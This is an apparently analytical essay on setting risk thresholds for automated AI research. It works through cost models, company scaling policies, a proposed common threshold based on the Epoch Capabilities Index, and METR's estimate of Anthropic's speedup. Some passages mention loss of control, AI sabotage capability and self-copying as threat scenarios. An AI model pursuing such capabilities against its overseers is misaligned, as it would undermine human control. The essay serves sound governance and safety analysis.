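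This works adequately for cyberattacks because people can count them, using breach reports, complaints to the police and databases of software flaws. Researchers can also let a model attack a simulated network and record how far it gets. One such simulation has 32 steps, and no model from before 2026 had finished it. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, finished it in six of ten.

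Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. They compare this with California's $1 billion damage threshold for catastrophic risk, although the law applies that threshold to a single incident, not a year's total.

The inputs to the $68 billion estimate are much less certain than the figure suggests. The baseline for global cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues also had to guess how much harm restricted access would prevent, and they left out any help that AI gives defenders. They firmly defend only the conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm. A rough model can support that conclusion because the estimate is so far above $1 billion. The conclusion holds across the whole interval, and about $18 billion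 would remain even with no harm from the less sophisticated attacks, where they think defensive AI is most mature.

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that would require extra safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They did not use the dollar figure to set this threshold, and they would keep it even if the estimate of harm changed. So even in the best-documented field, the formula mostly helps to explain why a threshold matters.

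### Why the formula fails for automated research

Biological attacks are already much harder to model than cyberattacks. Sophisticated ones have been so rare that analysts must rely on expert judgement for *N*, *P* and *h*, and have too few past attacks to check their estimates against. They can at least list the stages an attacker would have to complete and ask how much AI would help at each.

Automated AI research is harder to model this way. It is unclear what should count as an attempt, such as an experiment or a new model, or what should count as a success, and *h* depends on which harm follows. Cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control and concentrated power would each need their own *N*, *P* and *h*, and these numbers would keep changing as the research sped up. Anterola and colleagues judge this kind of risk modelling "not currently feasible" because there are so many routes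 to harm and no precedent to learn from. They instead use a threshold of five times the past trend in AI progress.

The cyber calculation is also falsely reassuring about automated research. Its lowest estimates of harm are for models that a company keeps to itself, because criminals outside the company can't easily use them. But a company is likely to use those same models for its most advanced research.

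A risk model that covers only a few scenarios could still help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, warns that such a model may give only a lower bound on the total risk. If faster research would push the risk from cyberattacks alone above the tolerable level, that is already a case for restricting the research. But even if the cyber risk stays below that level, other risks could make the research too dangerous.

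### Lines that need less modelling

Fist and colleagues give examples of several kinds of threshold that officials could consider, but say explicitly that they are not proposing any of them. The options differ a good deal in how much warning they would give.

| What the line measures | What would cross it | Likely warning before serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement | Scores on difficult reasoning tests rise faster across successive models than a set rate | Some, although evaluators need several models to see the change |
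| Cyber capability | An AI system develops an efficient attack on a widely used encryption system, such as RSA or AES | Little, if attackers get the method |
| Biological capability | Someone uses an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon with less than a set investment in commercially available equipment | Very little |
| Misalignment incidents | One or more incidents cause a set amount of harm within a set period | None for the harm already done, but perhaps some before a larger disaster |

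Counting incidents is attractive because it requires no predictions. If officials set the amount of harm low enough, small accidents could serve as warnings of large ones. But counting incidents would also give companies a reason not to report small accidents, so it would work only with strong reporting rules. The cyber and biological examples are so close to the harm itself that a sensible regulator would also want an earlier threshold.

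*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, offers a template that sets the threshold at the point where autonomous AI research makes machine-learning development *y*% faster, with a corresponding *z*% increase in the likelihood of losing control, but it leaves both values blank.

Setting a threshold this way requires knowing how quickly the danger rises with the speed of research. In an invented example, the yearly chance of losing control is 1 in 10,000 at today's speed, and society will tolerate 2 in 10,000. If each doubling of speed raises the chance by a quarter, research reaches the limit at about 8.6 times today's speed. If each doubling raises it by half, the limit is at about 3.3 times, and if each doubling also doubles the chance, the limit is at 2 times. Nobody has measured this relationship, and the limit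 varies more than fourfold across these three assumptions.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases such as the *z*% in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a 50% increase in the chance of losing control adds far more risk if that chance starts at 1 in 20 than if it starts at 1 in a million.

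Analysts could ask experts to estimate how the risk of disaster changes with the pace of AI progress. In a structured exercise, a facilitator might ask each expert for the chance of a disaster within a year if AI progress ran at two, four or eight times its past rate. The experts would then compare their reasons and revise their answers. Jackson and colleagues consider such judgements invaluable where data are scarce, but few people understand both AI development and the harm in question, and even they struggle to make informed estimates without some data. Good general forecasters might help, as might AI systems prompted to act as experts. The AI systems are much cheaper, but asking them how dangerous AI-run research is would be rather circular.

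The way analysts combine experts' estimates can determine whether the risk appears tolerable. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 1%, and the tolerable level is 0.2%. The median, 0.1%, is below that level, but the mean, 0.244%, is above it, almost entirely because of one expert. Experts disagree widely about automated research, so this problem would probably arise in practice. Officials should choose how to combine the estimates before they see them.

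### False alarms and missed alarms

A threshold can lead officials to restrict research that would have done no harm, which is a false alarm. It can also leave dangerous research unrestricted until it is too late, which is a missed alarm. Lowering the line causes more false alarms and fewer missed ones, so the choice depends on how often each error happens and what it costs:

$$\text{expected cost} = p_F \times C_F + p_M \times C_M$$

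Here *p*<sub>F</sub> and *p*<sub>M</sub> are the chances of a false alarm and a missed alarm, and *C*<sub>F</sub> and *C*<sub>M</sub> are their costs.

In an example with invented numbers, officials can set a low threshold at twice the past rate of AI progress or a high threshold at four times that rate. They imagine 100 possible futures. Unrestricted research leads to a disaster in 10 of them and is safe in the other 90. A false alarm costs $10 billion in delayed benefits.

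| | Low line (twice the past rate) | High line (four times) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, in 90 safe futures | 36 | 9 |
| Missed alarms, in 10 dangerous futures | 1 | 4 |
| Expected cost if a disaster costs $50 billion | **$4.1 billion** | **$2.9 billion** |
| Expected cost if a disaster costs $200 billion | **$5.6 billion** | **$8.9 billion** |

For the low line and the smaller disaster, the sum is 0.36 × $10 billion + 0.01 × $50 billion = $4.1 billion. The high line is better if a disaster costs $50 billion and the low line is better if it costs $200 billion, so a fourfold change in that one estimate is enough to reverse the decision. For comparison, the 90% interval for the yearly cost of cybercrime, which happens every day, spans a factor of ten.

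The low line causes 27 more false alarms than the high line and avoids three more disasters, so it is the better choice if a disaster costs more than nine times as much as a false alarm, which here means more than $90 billion. (Also counting the cost of justified slowdowns would raise this to $100 billion.) The low line is harder to justify when danger is less likely. If only 5 of the 100 futures are dangerous and the error rates stay the same, a disaster has to cost more than 19 times as much as a false alarm.

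### Time to respond

The example assumes that officials who get a warning can act on it in time. But people have to measure the speed of progress, agree that it has crossed the threshold, and move staff and computing power to other work. Progress may keep accelerating while they do this.

Suppose that research becomes dangerous at a speed *S*, that responding takes a time *t*, and that the speed doubles every *d* months. The threshold *T* then has to satisfy

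$$T \le S \times 2^{-t/d}$$

If research becomes dangerous at eight times the past rate, its speed doubles every six months, and a response takes six months, the threshold can be no higher than four times the past rate. It has to drop to twice the past rate if either the response takes a year or the speed doubles every three months. The second case is a particular worry with automated research, because better AI researchers could shorten the doubling time.

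In the earlier example, a slow response can change the decision even if the estimate of harm stays the same. If responding takes a year, a company that crosses the high line will reach 16 times the past rate before the restrictions take effect. Suppose officials now miss 9 of the 10 dangerous futures with the high line, but still only one with the low line. If a disaster costs $50 billion, the expected cost of the high line rises from $2.9 billion to $5.4 billion, so the low line is now cheaper at $4.1 billion.

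### How much margin to leave

Uncertainty about measurements is another reason to set thresholds early. The Berkeley report would set them at a "substantial" level of risk, before the risk becomes severe. It treats an AI system's ability to copy itself as a possible red line and recommends a threshold several levels earlier. It also suggests comparing the limit with the top of the range of plausible estimates as well as the average. If the average is below the limit but the top of the range is above it, evaluators should collect more data before they call the system safe.

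A margin can be too large. The Berkeley report recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds and warns against counting every detectable increase in capability as intolerable, since that would discourage companies from looking carefully for increases. Koessler and colleagues think the margin should be larger when the harm is more serious and irreversible, which would mean a large margin where people might permanently lose control of AI systems.

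A large margin is also easier to accept when the response is cheaper. In the example with two lines, a false alarm costs $10 billion because it slows research. If crossing the low line led only to extra tests and more human review, a false alarm might cost $1 billion. If those measures prevented disasters just as well, the low line would be worth it for any disaster that cost more than $9 billion. They probably wouldn't work quite as well, so it makes sense to have both lines, with tests and review at the low one and restrictions at the high one. Koessler and colleagues describe similar arrangements in other industries.

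### Do the numbers give false precision?

An expected cost of "$4.1 billion" can be mistaken for a measurement, so critics of this kind of analysis have good reason to object. Jackson and colleagues warn that a more detailed model can give "a false sense of accuracy" when its inputs are poor. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and most current models assume that none are. This assumption can greatly change the result. If an attack has five stages and an attacker has a 50% chance at each, the overall chance of success is about 3% if the stages are independent, but 50% if an attacker who can manage one stage can manage them all.

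No one can check the risk estimates against experience, because the disasters haven't happened and the threshold is meant to prevent them. A company that wants to continue its research can also choose inputs that keep its estimated risk below the threshold. A precise limit may even encourage this, since the company knows what number it needs.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that leaving them out doesn't avoid the judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make this judgement implicitly when they develop and release AI systems. A company that automates more of its research without estimating the risk has still decided that the risk is acceptable, but outsiders can't see what it assumed. Writing down a risk model shows where evidence is missing, even before anyone fills in the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026)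 add in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that numbers have a practical use, because they let people see that they are approaching a threshold. If the threshold is described only in words, people may not notice a problem until they are arguing about whether the company has already crossed it.

This is a convincing reason to publish estimates, but not to follow them mechanically. Officials could make the precision less misleading by publishing the break-even point as well as the expected costs. In the example, the low line is better if a disaster would cost more than $90 billion. People would only have to agree that the cost would exceed that amount, which is much easier to argue about than whether it would be $200 billion or $2 trillion.

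Koessler and colleagues suggest making risk estimates harder to manipulate by bringing in outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps on the way to harm, so that no one assessor controls the overall estimate. These steps are fairly clear for a biological attack, but somebody would first have to work out what they are for automated AI research.

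## What thresholds do AI companies use, and could they share one?

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to "set out thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company could choose its own thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues think the companies did so ad hoc and with little justification. In December 2025, METR compared twelve published safety policies and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Some laws now require companies to publish such policies, but the companies still write the thresholds themselves.

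### What the companies have written

Anthropic's threshold is the most detailed. It appears in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still listed by Anthropic as the current version on 2 December. Its test of speed is the doubled rate of progress described earlier, whether observed or expected. Anthropic measures the fastest past rate over at least three generations of models, and the trend must seem likely to lead to "even greater acceleration". According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the models of July had already crossed it.

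Crossing the threshold triggers less than one might expect. The work Anthropic lists alongside the threshold includes ambitious research projects on security, central logs of all its critical AI development, systematic checks on Claude's alignment, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Some of this work was already planned. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. The list also includes a way of finding holes in its safeguards that works better than paying outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company completed this on 6 October, about a month before it decided that it had crossed the threshold.

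The policy also describes much stricter measures, including security that could stop well-funded attackers from stealing a model, and controls that would bind even the chief executive. These are the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to delay if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race against even one careless rival, which is the situation people worry about most.

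OpenAI's threshold is simpler and much higher. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model crosses the threshold by "causing a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Crossing the threshold also has the most severe consequence of the three, since OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI doesn't precisely define "generational" or "several months", and it has an obvious incentive to interpret both in ways that let it keep working.

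Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets its threshold at a model that the company has used to accelerate AI development, with the result that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework gives no number for this, so two honest evaluators could agree that progress was 60% faster than before and still disagree about whether that was substantial. Crossing the threshold calls for level 3 on the company's scale of security measures against model theft.

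### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels the following March. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reached the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic then had to protect the model from theft by most attackers short of sophisticated state programmes, and make a written case that it had reduced the risk from any misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

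The higher level was a "dramatic acceleration", and Anthropic put a number on it. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train the best models grew 4.2-fold a year. More efficient algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give

$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35$$

so a typical year's progress was worth a 35-fold increase in computing power. Two years of progress in one would be worth 35², or about 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The estimate is rough, and squaring it makes it rougher. The factor of 3 was an informal guess, and a factor of 2 would have brought the threshold down to about 550.

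Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to specify and introduce the safeguards for each level before training or deploying a model that reached that level. The policy provided for pausing training if security lagged behind. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them and put the world at serious risk.

The lower level was the first to become hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy dropped this level, which was based on the work of an entry-level researcher. The threshold for research ability became whether AI could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, which is far harder to meet. A separate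 threshold now covers AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage, and serves part of the old level's purpose.

Version 3.0 kept the doubling, still referring to two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year. Anthropic changed the consequences more, replacing required safeguards, and the pause that enforced them, with plans it expects to carry out, public reports, and promises that depend on what competitors do.

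Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but for the most part this didn't happen. One problem was that nobody could tell for certain when a model had crossed. In biology, Claude passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Meanwhile, US policy had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the safeguards for the highest levels also looked impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its strictest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

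These reasons don't all support the same change. If it's unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can assume that it has, as version 2.2 required Anthropic to do. Anthropic says this worked fairly well internally, and that it introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost. The uncertainty did make the case less convincing to everyone else. But the argument for dropping the stricter promises is mostly about competitors, and even perfectly clear thresholds wouldn't make it stronger or weaker. Anthropic also considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but to its credit, it rejected that option.

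METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and mainly criticized its evidence, concluding that the report didn't adequately support its finding that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small, with questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It still accepted the finding, because evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6 supported it.

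METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of research speeding up a great deal before AI could do all of it. The doubling test should catch that case, but only if someone measures progress directly instead of asking whether the models can replace the staff. In version 3.4, Anthropic accepts that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences, but it hasn't added any for AI research.

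Version 3.4 did change the doubling test itself, and the new wording can make the test much harder to meet. Suppose that capabilities used to improve by 16 points a year on some index. Ideas then become harder to find, so the rate would have fallen to 8 without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 16. Under the April wording, Anthropic would compare 16 with the 8 expected without AI, and progress would count as doubled. Under the July wording, it must also compare 16 with the best sustained rate of the past, which was also 16, so progress would count as doubled only if it reached 32.

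Anthropic's explanation is that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect a runaway one. This is sensible if the worry is that new capabilities will arrive before the defences against them. It is less reassuring about oversight, because the company in the example depends on AI for half of its progress and people may understand much less of the work than they used to. (The test of whether AI could replace the whole research staff would eventually catch such a company, but probably late.)

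### A common threshold at five times the trend

Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could all accept without tightening their own. They propose one that is crossed when a model causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. This would be a minimum standard, and any company could keep a stricter threshold. Everyone would measure it in the same way, so outsiders could compare and audit companies, and a regulator could one day enforce it.

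The figure of five comes from OpenAI's threshold, which takes the most advanced AI to cross. A shared minimum that every company already accepts has to use the least strict existing threshold, the one the fewest models would trigger. Google DeepMind's wording is compatible with this figure because "substantially" can mean almost any number.

Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. A single benchmark can't measure further progress once models answer nearly every question correctly. The ECI uses all the available results to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. A model that does well on hard benchmarks therefore scores higher than one that does equally well on easy ones, even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.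 This lets Epoch add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on older ones. Anterola and colleagues also considered METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, but by May 2026 it contained only a few tasks that the best models couldn't do.

The zero point of the ECI is arbitrary, so a model with 160 points isn't twice as capable as one with 80. The threshold uses only the slope, which is the number of points a company's best models gain per year. The scores have followed a nearly straight line over time, and the slope of that line over some past period is the baseline, *r*<sub>0</sub>. Anterola and colleagues suggest using either 2018–2024, the period Anthropic previously named, or 2024 alone, as in OpenAI's framework.

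The baseline period has to stay fixed. If the baseline were always the previous year, and progress doubled in speed every year, the ratio would stay at two and never reach the threshold of five. After five years, progress would be 32 times as fast as at the start, but the company would still be under the threshold.

For each new model that beats all of the company's earlier ones, the rate of improvement is

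$$r_n = \frac{C_n - C_{n-1}}{t_n - t_{n-1}}$$

where *C*<sub>n</sub> is the score of the new model, *C*<sub>n−1</sub> is the score of the previous best, and the *t*s are their release dates. The company has crossed the threshold if

$$\frac{r_n}{r_0} \ge 5 \quad \text{and} \quad t_n - t_{n-1} \ge 3 \text{ months}$$

The second condition creates a problem for companies that release models often. A company with a new best model every two months could never satisfy it, no matter how fast it improved. Anterola and colleagues therefore allow evaluators to compare the new model with an earlier one, *k* models back:

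$$r_{n,k} = \frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}}$$

If progress is steady or speeding up, they need only go back to the most recent model that is at least three months older.

Claude Mythos Preview is their worked example. Anthropic published its system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, on 7 April 2026, with an ECI score of about 161. The previous best model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 152 points, but Anthropic had released it only 61 days earlier. So the comparison goes back one more model, to Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out on 24 November 2025, 134 days before Mythos Preview. The rate of improvement is

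$$r = \frac{161 - 145}{134} \times 365 \approx 43.6 \text{ points a year}$$

For the baseline, they use the line between Claude 3 Opus, with 122 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 138 points 357 days later:

$$r_0 = \frac{138 - 122}{357} \times 365 \approx 16.4 \text{ points a year}$$

The ratio is about 2.66, well short of five. To cross the threshold, Mythos Preview would have had to gain 30 points in those 134 days, for a score of about 175.

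Anterola and colleagues took the scores from the PDF of the system card and warn that they are somewhat imprecise. A baseline drawn through two models is also a crude version of a fitted trend. But even if each of the four scores were off by a point in whichever direction changed the ratio most, the ratio would lie between about 2.1 and 3.4, so errors of that size couldn't have hidden a threshold crossing.

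### One year ahead, by two routes

Five times the trend for three months sounds far more extreme than twice the trend for a year. Both put a company the same distance ahead of where it would have been. If progress runs at *m* times the trend for *T* years, the company makes *mT* years' worth of progress while the old trend would have produced *T* years' worth, so its lead is

$$\text{lead} = (m - 1) \times T$$

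For Anthropic's threshold, this is (2 − 1) × 1, or one year. For OpenAI's, it is (5 − 1) × ¼, also one year. In ECI points, with a baseline of 16.4, the company ends up 16.4 points above the trend in both cases. The appendix to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* derives the same result whether capabilities grow linearly or exponentially.

The thresholds are equivalent only if OpenAI's "several months" means three. If it means six, the lead at OpenAI's threshold is two years.

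A company that crosses the common five-times threshold will also cross Anthropic's by doubling the year's progress, unless it drops below the old trend afterwards. Three months at five times the trend and nine at the ordinary rate average exactly twice the trend over the year. But a company can also double its yearly progress without crossing the common threshold. If it improves at a steady two times the trend, after five years it will be five years ahead of the trend without ever having come close to the common threshold.

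Mythos Preview's pace shows how this could happen with realistic numbers. Anthropic moved at 2.66 times the trend for 134 days and gained about seven months on it. Roughly three more months at that pace would have brought the lead to a full year, the amount that both thresholds are supposed to represent. The common threshold would still not have applied, then or later, unless the pace almost doubled again.

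Suppose a company starts at the trend rate of progress and its rate doubles every year. Its average over the preceding 12 months reaches twice the trend after about 18 months, when it is 1.1 years ahead. Its average over the preceding three months reaches five times the trend only after about 29 months, when it is four years ahead. The two thresholds represent the same lead only if progress jumps from the old rate to the new one. If progress speeds up gradually, the common three-month threshold comes about a year later, by which time the company has gained nearly three more years on the trend.

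Anterola and colleagues' July 2026 paper uses Anthropic's April wording, which Anthropic had replaced twelve days before publication. The new wording loosens the link between the thresholds. If the fastest sustained rate before AI's help was 20 points a year, above the baseline of 16.4, Anthropic's threshold would require 40 points in a year. A company that ran at five times the baseline for three months and at the ordinary rate for nine would gain only about 33, so it would cross the supposed floor without meeting Anthropic's test. This may never matter in practice, but it shows that a common threshold can quickly stop matching the policies it is meant to unite.

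### Can the index bear the weight?

The proposal measures past progress. Mythos Preview's 16 points came from work that Anthropic did before the model existed, so the score can't reflect whatever the model adds to later research. Anterola and colleagues present this as an advantage. They argue that if the measured rate is already five times the trend, the true rate is probably higher by the time anyone reads the result, so no company can complain that the warning came too early.

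This argument gives companies a good reason to accept the threshold, but it is a poor reason to rely on the threshold as a warning. In the earlier case, research becomes dangerous at eight times the past rate, and its speed doubles every six months. By the time the three-month average reaches five times the past rate, the current rate is already about 5.9 times, and it will reach eight about two and a half months later. Within that time, evaluators would have to test the model, publish the score and settle any dispute about it, and the company would have to act.

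Release dates are another weak point because companies choose them. The table applies the same baseline of 16.4 points a year to several comparisons, the last two of which are hypothetical.

| Comparison | Points gained | Days | Points a year | Multiple of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 7 | 73 | 35.0 | 2.14 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |
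| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, released 90 days later | 16 | 224 | 26.1 | 1.59 |
| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, released 42 days earlier | 16 | 92 | 63.5 | 3.88 |

Holding Mythos Preview back for 90 days would have cut the ratio from 2.66 to 1.59 without changing the model or the research. A company might delay a model deliberately to stay below a threshold, or for the good reason that it needed more safety testing, but the measurement would be equally wrong in both cases.

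Long gaps between releases cause a similar error. If a company works at the ordinary rate for three months and at five times that rate for the next three, and releases nothing in between, the formula gives an average of three times the ordinary rate. The company passes even though it has done what the threshold describes.

Anterola and colleagues recognize the first of these problems. They write that evaluators would ideally use the date on which a model became available inside the company, and that outside auditors may be needed to observe capabilities in time if a company delays a release. That would fix most of the trouble, but the proposal would lose its main attraction, which is that anyone can check the threshold from published scores. Checking it would instead require access to the company's unreleased models. Testing at fixed intervals, whatever the release schedule, would also catch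 the burst that is lost in the six-month average.

The choice of benchmarks may also affect the index's slope. Anterola and colleagues point out that the index only has to capture how fast capabilities change, so it can miss some important abilities and still be informative. They also cite an analysis by Ho and colleagues, who developed the index, which found that the slope was fairly robust to which benchmarks were used. Both points are fair for the long, steady trend of the past, but it is less clear that they would hold for a sudden break, when a few new, difficult benchmarks may determine most of the difference between the latest models. Companies may also train harder on the abilities the index measures, which would raise the slope without a matching gain elsewhere. If the gain came in something that benchmarks barely test, such as judgement about which experiments are worth running,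 the slope might hardly move. Anterola and colleagues accept that each new benchmark will require a fresh check.

Scores also depend on how much computing power a model may use while answering and on the software that connects it to its tools. If more computing power or better software mainly helps newer models, an ordinary test understates their progress, so a finding that a company has crossed the threshold still holds. If older models benefit too, evaluators have to recalculate the baseline.

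The hardest question is whether AI caused the speedup. The proposed wording refers to "a model causing AI progress" to accelerate, but the formula does not test for a cause. A company that bought five times as many chips could cross the threshold without any automation. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, after interviewing the people who had done it. A ratio of six would have crossed the formula's threshold, even though by Anthropic's account the wording would not have applied.

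Anterola and colleagues suggest that evaluators look for other evidence, such as whether scores on benchmarks of AI research also jumped and whether the company suddenly increased the computing power it used for training or experiments. They also argue that the cause may not matter. Faster progress makes it harder to prepare for cyberattacks, biological weapons and job losses, so it could justify extra safety measures even when nobody knows what caused it.

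Whether that reply succeeds depends on what the threshold triggers. The cause of the faster progress hardly matters if crossing the threshold leads to better security and more testing, but it matters a great deal if crossing it leads to restrictions on automated research, because a company whose progress comes from new chips would lose its AI assistants and go on improving almost as fast as before. Anthropic's requirement that automation *plausibly* explains a substantial part of the doubling is a reasonable compromise. It rules out a company that sped up only by buying more chips, without requiring proof, which would come too late.

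A shared threshold would also have to account for companies' different starting points. Anterola and colleagues fit the baseline to each company's own models, so a company that used to gain 10 points a year would cross the threshold at 50 points a year, and one that used to gain 20 would cross at 100. The slower company might cross by catching up, for instance by copying methods its rivals had published, while the leader improved faster in absolute terms and stayed below its own threshold. They mention an industry-wide baseline as an alternative, which would treat companies equally. A company that was catching up could still cross that threshold, so a rule aimed at dangerous new capabilities should probably apply only near the frontier.

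AI companies also do not yet share a common set of scores. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from a different selection of benchmarks, and warns that its figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's. This does not affect the Mythos calculation, because both the rate and the baseline come from Anthropic's version. But if every company calculated its own version, each could choose the benchmarks on which its progress looked slowest, which would defeat the purpose of a common threshold. Epoch or another outside body would have to run the same tests on every company's models.

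With that arrangement, the companies could share a trigger fairly soon, but sharing a response would be a bigger step. Today the same measured speedup would require OpenAI to halt development under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind to tighten its security, and Anthropic to do little it hadn't already planned. The company with the most to lose from crossing the threshold would therefore have the strongest reason to dispute the score.

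## How close is AI research to these thresholds?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its research from the inside. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

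METR's estimate of twice the old rate is almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold for speed, but far short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's framework and in the common threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose. METR is quite unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, but even 3 is well below 5. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR doesn't know how far the gains carry over to messier work.

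*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models and the date on which most employees could first use each one, information that outsiders normally lack. Using those dates avoids relying on public release dates, which a company can choose. But METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, and partway through the study Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

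Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

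METR kept control of its conclusions, so the redactions don't suggest that Anthropic dictated them. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about what was redacted. METR needs companies' goodwill for future access, and it admits that criticizing redactions could reduce that goodwill. Publishing everything might still leave readers unsure whether METR's conclusions are right, because METR thought that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

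### Measuring the change in pace

The public part of METR's case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a given date and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one.

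METR's main analysis places the break at October 2025 and estimates that the new rate is 1.9 times the old one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A year at that rate would leave a company 0.9 years ahead of its old trend, compared with the one-year lead that Anthropic's threshold represents.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in this estimate because it covers only errors in each model's score. The estimate also depends on what analysts assume about how difficulty is spread across the tasks. Suppose a company used to gain 16 points a year and now gains 30, for a ratio of about 1.9. If a different assumption shrinks the gaps between the strongest models by a quarter, the recent gain becomes 22.5 points and the ratio drops to 1.4. METR tried alternative assumptions and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

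The ratio was also 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison could understate its real progress.

A single large improvement can at first look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company usually gains 16 points a year, and one year a single improvement adds another 12. It gains 28 points that year, or 1.75 times the old rate. If it gains 16 again the next year, its two-year total is 44 points instead of 32, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. If the pace had risen to 28 points a year and stayed there, the ratio would have remained 1.75.

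Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one such jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise continued as before. The public models alone leave that possibility open. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, whereas the effect of a one-off jump should have faded. This is fairly good evidence that the change has lasted, although it doesn't show what caused it.

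### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This figure is a subjective judgement. METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI later became the main cause.

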